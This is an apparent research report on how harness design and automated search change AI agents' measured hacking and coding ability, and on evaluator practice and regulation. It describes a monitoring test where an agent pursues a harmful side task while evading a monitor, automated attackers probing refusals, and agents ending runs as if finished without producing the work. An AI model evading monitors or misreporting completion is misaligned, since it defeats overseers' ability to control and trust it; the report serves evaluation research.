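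Ullah and colleagues compared these variants on the same 80 tasks they used for the headline score, so that score of 55% may be somewhat optimistic. Repeating a test of one finished skill changed the score by only two or three points, and a 17-point gain is large enough that some of it would remain after a reasonable correction. Besides the results of each attempt, the search used published reports and the developers' fixes for its practice tasks. Without that material, GPT-5.4-mini went from 36% to 45%. An attacker could also use such material for old flaws, since it is public.

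#### Finding flaws without a description

Wang and colleagues set a harder task, in which the agent has the software's source code but no description of the flaw. Their method, EvoHunt, starts with an empty "playbook" of written guidance. One agent audits software, an evaluator compares its findings with the known flaw, and another agent revises the playbook. The search used 813 serious vulnerabilities published from 2023 to 2025, and the test used 371 from the first four months of 2026. Splitting the tasks by date makes memorised answers less likely because GPT-5.4's training data, for example, ends in August 2025.

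GPT-5.4 found and demonstrated 4 of the 371 flaws with an empty playbook and 23 (6.2%) with the finished one. The open model GLM-5.1 managed 31 using a playbook from its own search. Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial product built for this kind of work, managed 13.

The sixfold gain is less dramatic because it started from 1.1%, and GPT-5.4 still missed almost 94% of the flaws. On a safety test with a pass mark of 50%, the result would be the same before and after the search. But an attacker who can choose among thousands of programs doesn't need a high success rate on each. The search also started from an empty playbook, which is a low baseline, though the result for GLM-5.1 suggests that it did more than supply guidance any professional would have written.

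The playbooks also helped smaller models. GLM-5.1's playbook raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 2.4% to 6.5%. A search on a strong open model can therefore produce a text file that improves a model small enough to run on modest hardware.

When the searcher is a coding agent that can open files, it might come across the test tasks, so held-out scores like these need safeguards. *MetaVul* (2026), which describes a harness search for detecting vulnerable code, runs each agent in a sandbox with limited data access. The sandbox also excludes user settings and default instruction files that could influence the agent.

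### Real software, but no defenders

Some harnesses produced by automated search have found flaws that nobody knew about. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes AgentFlow, a search method that can change the roles, prompts, tools and ways of communicating in a team of agents. It uses signals from the target program to identify which part of the harness caused a failure. With Kimi K2.5, one of the open models in Fan and colleagues' study, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, two of them critical. EvoHunt has led to 28 confirmed reports across 18 open-source projects.

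AgentFlow also reached 84.3% on TerminalBench-2 with Opus 4.6. Automatic search has now passed the best hand-built harness in the *Meta-Harness* comparison, which scored 81.8% with the same model.

The discoveries in Chrome show that a searched harness can work on heavily tested software, but not that the search was necessary. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a workflow that a researcher built to find vulnerabilities. The workflow found new flaws in widely used software with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Measuring what search adds would require running a searched harness and a good hand-built one with the same model, on the same program and at the same cost.

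Finding a flaw in a copy of Chrome is also different from breaking into an organisation. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* points out that capture-the-flag platforms usually present one known target with no active defences, while real attackers must first find a vulnerable machine and then work against active defences. Wang and colleagues excluded any flaw that needs a live outside service to reproduce. Wei and colleagues tested only on benchmarks, as did Fan and colleagues.

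The searches in these studies rewarded success and did not penalize detection. A harness that succeeds by trying many approaches might set off alarms on a monitored network, so the benchmark gain would overstate the danger. When an attacker can copy the software and attack it in private, no alarm goes off before the final attempt, and the measured gains are a better guide to the danger.

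## Does the harness still matter when the model is strong?

Most of the large gains so far came from models well behind the frontier, such as GPT-3.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen2.5-Coder. A sceptic could argue that better models will remove the problem, because a strong model plans its work, checks it and recovers from mistakes without a harness that forces it to. A test that uses a simple loop with a command line would then measure nearly everything the model can do, and an attacker's search would add little.

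*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) supports part of this argument. Harness components that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. But a task longer than the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, will always need some harness.

### Shrinking differences on software bugs

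The sceptic's best figures come from a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for three models in openly available harnesses. The last column gives the difference between the two scores as a share of the tasks that the model failed in its worst harness.

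| Model | Lowest | Highest | Spread | Share of failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 38.8 | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6 | 53.6 | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 0.8 | 3% |

Some narrowing was inevitable, because a model that solves 76.8% of the tasks can't gain more than 23.2 points. But that limit doesn't fully explain the narrowing, because the best harness avoided a fifth of GPT-4o's failures and almost none of Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5's lower score also came from mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines of Python.

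The comparison also covers six harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only two for Opus 4.5, and a larger collection will usually have a wider spread. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest score is labelled June 2024, while the survey's notes refer to a version of the model from October 2024, so that score probably belongs to an older version. Without it, the model's spread falls from 20 points to 4.6.

Opus 4.5's mini-SWE-agent score used extended reasoning. With medium reasoning, it was 74.4%, so the reasoning setting made three times as much difference as the choice between the two harnesses. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own closed harness, which would avoid 18% of mini-SWE-agent's failures, nearly as large a share as for GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues warn that their table is not a controlled experiment, and other settings may also have contributed to the 80.9% score. On TerminalBench-2, they found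 a median spread of 13.6 points across 20 models.

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar narrowing on SWE-bench. It compares the strongest model in a simple loop with the best agent at the time. The best agent's advantage peaked in late 2024, at almost 40%, and has since shown signs of shrinking. UK AISI can't tell whether harnesses are becoming less useful, the benchmark is running out of hard tasks, or harness builders need time to catch up with new models. The last possibility matters because a new model will seem to need no special harness until somebody builds one for it.

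Differences between harnesses can be larger on a harder benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The same model's scores varied by 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable frontier models. These scores come from a public leaderboard, so they have some of the same weaknesses as the survey's scores.

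### Controlled comparisons

Starace tested the sceptic's prediction in the GAIA study, registering the hypothesis before collecting data that frontier models would be less sensitive to the harness than mid-tier ones. The study compared a plain loop, a harness where the model takes the roles of planner, actor and rater in turn, and a harness where the model writes a complete plan before starting work. Each model tried 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness, leaving out runs spoiled by a software fault.

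| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap between harnesses shrank as the three Claude models got stronger, as the sceptic predicts. On the harder ones, Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap, rising from 56% in the plain loop to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 gained little from any harness at either level, so a model's general strength doesn't determine how much a harness will help it. Counting the spoiled runs as failures halves Opus's gap on the harder questions and raises it to 13 points on the easier ones, where the gap then no longer shrinks steadily as the models get stronger.

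The plain loop also used a web browser where the other two harnesses used web search, and it had no text editor. Its low score with Opus may come from these tool differences rather than the lack of a plan. The distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it makes the result weaker evidence that strong models need help with planning. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that reasons at length before acting might do some of the planning itself, which could narrow the gap.

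#### Repairing software and writing it from scratch

For software engineering, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a much more elaborate product. The study tested both on three benchmarks, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength, also without reasoning mode.

On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the choice of harness made only a small difference with the strongest models. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest very little and the middle ones more. With the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, a difference of two tasks. Both harnesses failed about two thirds of the tasks, so a ceiling effect can't explain the small gap.

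The other two benchmarks showed the opposite pattern. ProgramBench gives the agent a working program to run and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. GitTaskBench gives it varied tasks that involve finding and using existing code. The weaker models gained little or nothing from OpenCode on either benchmark, while the stronger ones gained consistently. The table shows the scores of the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

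| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few files. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks, in which case the models would already have learned some of what the harness provides. A ProgramBench task, by contrast, can require tens of thousands of lines of code, and the agent has to decide what to investigate.

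One task was to recreate jq, a command-line tool for processing data. In the mini-SWE-agent harness, the agent ran the original program 133 times to study its behaviour, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. In a harness with better tools and specialised helper agents, it ran the original only 43 times, and its version passed 68%. On another program, the same change of harness instead increased the number of trial runs, from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

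Adding features to the harness didn't always help. Helpers with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program with the original, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points. Compressing the conversation to save space lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. An evaluator who replaces a simple loop with a more elaborate harness could therefore get a lower score from the same model.

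#### Partial success and complete success

How much the harness appears to matter also depends on what counts as success. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 workplace tasks, such as updating records and writing reports. Each task had several parts, and an agent could earn partial credit.

Stronger models' average scores varied less across harnesses (the rank correlation between a model's average and its variation was −0.76). But the share of tasks completed in full showed no such trend (the correlation was +0.16). GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, yet its share of fully completed tasks ranged from 23% to 32% depending on the harness. GLM-5.3's ranged from 22% to 36%. Full completion is usually the more relevant measure for an attack, since one missing step can make the rest useless.

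Each combination ran only once per task, so luck probably accounts for several points of these ranges. Yao and colleagues found that choosing the best harness for each model, instead of one harness for all ten, raised the full-completion rate on held-out tasks by only 2.5 to 2.7 points. An evaluator who picks a good general-purpose harness would therefore do almost as well as someone who picks from the same seven for each model, but an attacker who searches for new harnesses has many more options.

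### METR's harnesses against commercial ones

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's estimates of it mostly come from two general-purpose harnesses, the simple ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose the next action, and others rate the proposals. Companies have put far more work into their coding products, so people have asked whether METR's harnesses make models look weaker than they are.

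METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct for Opus 4.5, or between Codex and METR's own harness, Triframe, for GPT-5. METR used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times to show how much a comparison depends on luck. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence for GPT-5 leans towards Triframe.

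Claude Code might have needed a larger token budget than ReAct, so METR raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the estimated time horizon barely changed. However, METR describes its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex as rough and expects that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could improve them moderately. It also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might work much better in Codex, though it doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon.

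METR's tests had no user, which put the commercial products at a disadvantage because they normally work with a person who can answer questions and correct mistakes. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more for the user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

METR's result is good evidence that a famous product won't automatically beat a simple harness, which fits Claude Code's low score with Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench-2. It is much weaker evidence about a harness that an automatic search has tailored to the tasks, because neither product was tailored that way. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If so, the comparison already used the better of METR's two harnesses for each model, and an evaluator who used only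 one of them by default would have tested one model in its worse harness.

### What a harness can compute that a model cannot

All these results depend on the models and harnesses available at the time. In October 2026, Gai, Block and Risteski asked a more general question in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, which was whether a harness can give a model an ability that the model itself could not gain through training.

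The example is finding a route on a map of one-way streets. The model has the easy job of answering whether a street leads directly from one place to another. The harness keeps a list of the places it has reached. For each place on the list, it asks the model about every other place and adds any new places it can reach. It continues until it reaches the destination or has no places left to check. For a map with N places, this takes at most N² questions.

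Now suppose the model has no harness and must read the whole map and say whether a route exists. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, but a route can be as long as the number of places on the map. A standard model of this kind can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The route problem is one of the hardest in a class called NL. Most researchers believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth model of reasonable size can answer correctly on every map.

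A little written reasoning doesn't help. Suppose the model can write 3·log₂(n) symbols before answering, where n is the length of the input and each symbol is a 0 or a 1. The number of different texts it could write is

2^(3·log₂ n) = n³.

A circuit could check all n³ of them at once, which adds only a fixed number of layers. The same argument works for any fixed set of symbols and any fixed multiple of log n.

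Longer reasoning can help, since a model that writes enough steps can do the harness's work on the page. Gai and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic problems that take 20 steps to solve, teaching each model to write a different number of those steps. With a harness that checked every step and went back after mistakes, accuracy was high for all of them. Without it, models that had learned only a few steps did far worse, but those that had learned 19 or 20 matched the harness. This supports the sceptic, because today's strongest models do write long chains of reasoning. (The harness also had a perfect verifier for every step, which few real tasks offer.)

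Using a larger model also closed the gap. On competition maths, a harness that made 85 calls to the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6%. When the same model was trained to imitate the harness in one pass, it scored only about 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored higher than the harness.

The theorem covers only the hardest cases of one problem, and models with little room to reason, so it doesn't show that every strong model needs a harness. It does show that the harness's advantage depends on how much computation a task requires compared with what the model can do in its own reasoning. Better models can handle larger tasks alone, but a large enough task will still exceed their limits. In another experiment, harnesses that made at most seven calls gave no clear benefit to a small model with extensive training in olympiad proofs. A much larger harness did help,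 but its full record was more than five times as long as the context window the researchers intended for training.

### Where to expect a large gap

The spread between the best and worst of a few existing harnesses differs from the elicitation gap. It overstates the gap for an evaluator who already uses the best of those harnesses, and it leaves out any improvement a search could find. But the spread and the gap should both be large under the same conditions.

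For the harness to matter, the task must be hard for the model but not hopeless. If the model almost always succeeds in a simple loop, no harness can add much, and if it fails in every harness, there is no difference between them. These limits can also create false trends. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared five harnesses on models with between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters and could not tell whether the harness mattered more or less as models grew. Scores near zero in one harness made the effect of the harness appear to grow with model size, and scores near the maximum made it appear to shrink.

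Long, open-ended tasks should also produce large gaps even with strong models, as ProgramBench shows. Many tests for dangerous abilities are closer to ProgramBench than to a routine bug fix. If strong models do well in simple harnesses partly because they were trained on familiar tasks, the gap may also be larger on an evaluator's private tasks, which developers can't train on directly.

Weak and cheap models usually have more to gain, as on the business tasks, where Gemma's average rose from 31% to 80%. In Wang and Huang's experiments, 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as if the work were finished. A harness that keeps such a model working can raise a score that would otherwise be zero. But the weaker models in *Beyond the Model* gained little from OpenCode on open-ended tasks, so a weak model may do best with a simple harness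 suited to its particular faults.

Unfamiliar tools alone can cause large score gaps. In *Harness-Bench*, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8 scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in another harness, Goose. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, but in Goose the model has to read text files through the command line. In a sample of 261 runs in Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, and 68 of them were attempts to read a file. Other models switched to the command line. A search that reads full traces would probably find this fault quickly, and adding the missing tool might recover much of the lost score.

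## What do evaluators do now, and what do the rules ask of them?

Evaluators still do most elicitation by hand. Researchers choose a harness, read the failed runs, fix what they can, and run the real test on a fixed budget. Some of these budgets have grown a lot since mid-2025. Anthropic now also searches for prompts automatically when it tests whether a model can evade monitoring, but it describes no such search for its hacking tests. Under European rules, developers should keep up with what attackers could do, but the rules don't specify a method or budget.

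### Elicitation by hand

In March 2024, METR (2024) published guidelines that break this work into steps. They aim to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further effort, without making the evaluator put in all of that effort first. The evaluator starts with the best harness available and improves it on development tasks, keeping the test tasks separate. Someone then reads each failed run and decides which of three kinds of failure it was:

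- **Spurious.** The failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, the agent submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. The evaluator fixes the problem and runs the task again, or simply counts the run as a success.
- **Real.** The failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to improve the agent on the development tasks, but any real failures left on the test tasks count against it.
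- **Tradeoff.** The failure has an easy fix for this task that could do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but an agent told to check less may make more mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can fix tradeoffs on the test tasks, or work on them beforehand and accept the failures that remain.

Evaluators continue this work until they have dealt with every spurious failure and all the major types of other failure. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five biggest. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests testing that declaration later by having another team try to find one.

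The procedure resembles the loop a meta-agent runs, except that people read the traces and write the revisions. People can try far fewer harnesses than a program can, but they can give the model credit for a fix that nobody has built, which makes the estimate more cautious. An evaluator who wants to represent an attacker who has one kind of target should take METR's first option for tradeoffs and fix them on the test tasks too.

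METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

#### An early estimate of the gain

METR also tried to measure how much its own elicitation added. It built four harnesses of increasing complexity and ran them with GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, allowing 500,000 tokens per task. The simplest harness had only a command line and Python, and scored 30%. The most elaborate scored 38%. At every step, it generated eight possible actions and took the one rated highest by a second model, which had been trained on 8,947 human ratings. With a margin of error of six points on each score, the difference was not statistically significant.

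OpenAI's own training of GPT-4 after pretraining had made a much larger difference, raising the score in the simplest harness from 5% to 30%. METR took this as tentative evidence that an outside team can't easily add much once a developer has trained a model to act as an agent. But METR had tried only a few techniques and still expected substantial room for improvement. Automatic searches have since produced larger gains than METR's with much stronger models, such as the 18.5 points that SelfOp added to GPT-5.4's score on known software flaws.

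#### The UK government's checklist

UK AISI has turned its elicitation practice into a checklist for its teams working on cyber risks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Researchers have to establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They also guard against test answers leaking into development, and record failed techniques so that colleagues don't repeat them.

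For the harness, the checklist covers finding and fixing serious failures, making sure the agent uses its tools properly, and trying all the prompting techniques that might help. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats its advice on the more creative parts as evolving norms. The published protocol doesn't mention automatic search, though an optimizer could do much of the prompt testing.

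### What the tests varied in mid-2025

Wei and colleagues, who ran the $36 experiment, compared their method with earlier cyber evaluations by checking which parts of the agent each one had varied. The table shows the three official reports they examined. Two are system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and the third is a joint report by the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes.

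| Report | Attempts per task | Step limit | Searched for better prompts or workflows, or retrained the model on its own successes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Up to 12 | Not varied | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to 30 | Not varied | No |
| UK and US institutes, o1 | Up to 10 | Varied from 1 to 100 | No |

The academic benchmarks in the comparison varied even less. Cybench used three attempts, NYU CTF used five, and InterCode varied the number of steps from one to ten.

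The table records only what each evaluation varied, so a team could have spent weeks tuning its prompt by hand and still get a "No". The repeated attempts also caught a good deal that a single attempt would have missed. OpenAI estimated its pass@12 from 16 runs. By the formula given earlier, a task that the agent solved in only one of those 16 runs contributes

1 − C(15, 12) / C(16, 12) = 1 − 455/1,820 = 75%

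to pass@12, compared with about 6% to pass@1.

But running the same agent repeatedly can't show how well a different harness would perform. In Fan and colleagues' tests, revising the harness between attempts beat 16 attempts with the same agent by 13.6 points.

### Longer runs find more

The best-documented change since then is longer runs. UK AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each tested frontier models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its private cyber tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, a hundred times METR's limit in 2024, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used harnesses that compress the history of a long run to fit the model's context window.

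Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra budget than newer ones. This fits an earlier result from Wei and colleagues, whose open model stopped improving after 40 steps. According to AISI, recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators typically allow.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator who stops at a given budget may therefore report a lower success rate than the model would reach with more tokens.

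There are several reasons not to read too much into the 8%:

- The samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and the curves could shift with more runs.
- UK AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the harness, although newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness.
- All the tasks were cyber tasks. METR's results suggest that some software engineering tasks don't show the same continued improvement.
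- UK AISI doesn't report whether one run of 50 million tokens beats five separate runs of 10 million, which would use the same number of tokens. Some of the late successes might also have come from trying again.

At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. But evaluating a harness takes many tasks and several repeats of each. At $10 a run, a hundred tasks with ten repeats would cost about $10,000 for one harness. Scoring 60 harnesses that thoroughly, about as many as a typical Meta-Harness search tries, would cost $600,000. A real search would use fewer repeats for most candidates, but the expense helps explain why evaluators have raised the token limit before searching for a better harness.

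Irregular proposes choosing the budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks this cost is high at small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. If $1 attempts succeed 1% of the time, $10 attempts 20% and $100 attempts 30%, the cost per success is $100, $50 and about $333. The $10 budget is the most economical, but an evaluator who stopped there would measure a 20% success rate when the model can reach 30%. An attacker who badly wants one particular target might pay for $100 attempts.

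UK AISI also wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, money and time, so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or tight limits. Some organisations do this, but not consistently.

### The system cards of 2026

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports four tests of hacking ability. Anthropic ran them on Mythos with safeguards switched off to measure the underlying model's ability.

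ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a browser component into a working attack. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 using the fixed harness supplied by the benchmark's creators, with 300 turns per run and five trials for each of 41 flaws. It ran the whole test in two versions. In one, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the harness told the model to keep trying if it stopped early without full success. Adding this one message raised the average score from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Across both versions, the model succeeded completely in 222 of 410 runs.

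In a test on the Firefox browser, the model had five trials for each of 50 starting points and succeeded in 245 of the 250 trials. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, Anthropic compared two-hour and six-hour limits. The fourth test used about 830 starting points in open-source software, and the model was given no clues about particular flaws. Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 targets. Anthropic doesn't describe searching for a better harness in any of the four tests.

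A fixed harness makes sense for comparing models, because differences between harnesses can't be mistaken for differences between models. It is less suitable for estimating what an attacker could achieve, though how much less depends on the test. A better harness could add at most two points to the 98% score on Firefox, but scores on ExploitBench have far more room to rise.

Anthropic did use automatic search elsewhere in the same evaluation. In LinuxArena, an agent has instructions to do an ordinary job on a computer and also complete a harmful side task without alerting a second model that monitors it. Anthropic used an automated prompt optimizer to find instructions that made the agent succeed unnoticed more often. Anthropic then tested every model with the standard prompt and the optimized ones, and reported each model's best result. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts with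 extended reasoning off and 13% with it on. Anthropic attributes much of this to the optimized prompts, which markedly raised the results of every model compared except Claude Sonnet 5.

Better elicitation also makes old results hard to compare with new ones. Anthropic therefore ran an equivalent search for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, against the weaker monitor in use when that model came out. Mythos Preview's rate reached 15%. Without this search, part of the apparent difference between the two models would have come from the improved prompts.

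Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of search was missing, though they were studying a different danger. The results call for some caution because the optimizer worked on LinuxArena itself and Anthropic reported the best prompt for each model, so the scores partly reflect luck. Anthropic also doesn't report the search budget, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger search would have found much more.

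Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. In Anthropic's own test, the model found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card by the blogger thezvi, describes ExploitBench as essentially saturated, meaning scores are near the maximum. On ExploitGym, the model succeeded on 341 of the 869 flaws, though some of the 869 may be impossible to exploit.

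When a benchmark is saturated, a better harness may no longer raise scores. The elicitation gap may have closed, or it may still appear on a harder test. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, the benchmark SelfOp used, because its models' scores had become too high to be informative.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability as Critical. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The elicitation gap matters less for a rating like this one. A better harness might make GPT-6 Astra more dangerous, but the model already meets the Critical threshold.

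OpenAI uses automated attackers to test its safeguards. Some of them hold a conversation with the model, read its answers and change their approach. OpenAI reports the results by the number of attempts the attacker gets. With k attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so its pass rate is one minus the attacker's pass@k. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would withstand all 100 of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

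These attackers search for a way past the model's refusals, not for the harness in which it hacks best. But evaluators could report a harness search the same way, by plotting the share of tasks solved against the money spent on searching.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers cybersecurity, machine-learning research, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

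Companies differ in how much they disclose about their methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a table comparing what they publish about cyber tests. For one company, the table lists an elicitation set-up with a command line and Python, the same two tools as in the Inspect agent. For another, it lists threat modelling and how that company designed its challenges.

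### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework for managing those risks.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter calls for at least state-of-the-art elicitation and, for misuse risks, elicitation that matches what the relevant misuse actors could realistically carry out. This is close to saying that evaluators must match an attacker's search, but the Code doesn't prescribe a search method or a budget. How much search evaluators should match depends largely on which attackers count as realistic. Judging by Ullah and colleagues' figures, the practice runs behind GPT-5.4-mini's improved instructions cost about $160, which almost anyone could afford. Far fewer attackers could carry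 out a search that needs thousands of long runs on a private copy of a target.

Similar language appears in company documents. METR (2025) hosts a safety and security framework that requires state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, to avoid underestimating what a model can do. It also calls for safety margins, which can partly substitute for search. With a margin, an evaluator can act before the measured score reaches the danger threshold, leaving room for improvements nobody has found yet. The evaluator still needs some evidence of how large those improvements could be.

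California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Whether a developer can be fined therefore depends partly on what its framework promises, and a vague promise about elicitation is easier to keep than a precise one.

#### How firm the companies' commitments are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether a company's elicitation matches what threat actors could do. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored only 54%.

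These scores measure written commitments, and a company could elicit its models' capabilities more or less thoroughly than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues drew their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their risk management, so low scores from a young industry are not very surprising. Low scores still mean that outsiders have few commitments to hold a company to.

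Part of the weakness is that the thresholds are vague. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Anthropic's higher cyber tier, for example, covers a model that can run whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay in a system. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 had reached it. thezvi asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind about the newer model, and does not know the answer.

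When a threshold rests on overall judgement, the elicitation gap is harder to assess because nobody can say in advance how many extra points would change the verdict.

Companies also revise their frameworks often. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Companies can use revisions to add new elicitation methods as attackers adopt them, but Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

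### Why compute thresholds miss harness search

Laws often single out models for the most scrutiny based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law uses 10²⁶. Searching for a better harness doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't count toward either threshold.

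Elicitation can still have a large effect on capability. At the low end of UK AISI's estimate, it improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model trained with half the EU's compute threshold would then perform like one trained with two and a half times the threshold, but its official compute figure would stay the same. This comparison is rough because the benefit of elicitation depends on the task.

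Counting the search compute wouldn't help much either. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the eight hours in Wei and colleagues' experiment come to at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/350,000 of the EU's threshold. Yet those eight hours produced a large gain on the InterCode tasks.

California's earlier bill, SB-1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models that someone fine-tuned after release, within a specified compute limit. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a new prompt or set of tools would not have triggered that provision.

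## Must an evaluator run the same search as an attacker?

The EU's Code leaves open how evaluators should match realistic attackers. On the most demanding reading, evaluators must run the attacker's search themselves, on the attacker's budget. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Anyone who claims that a model is safe from misuse is making a claim about what attackers could achieve with it.
2. Attackers can search for better harnesses.
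3. Their searches will find configurations that beat an evaluator's fixed harness.
4. A low score in a fixed harness therefore doesn't support the safety claim.
5. Only a search as thorough as the attacker's can supply the missing support.

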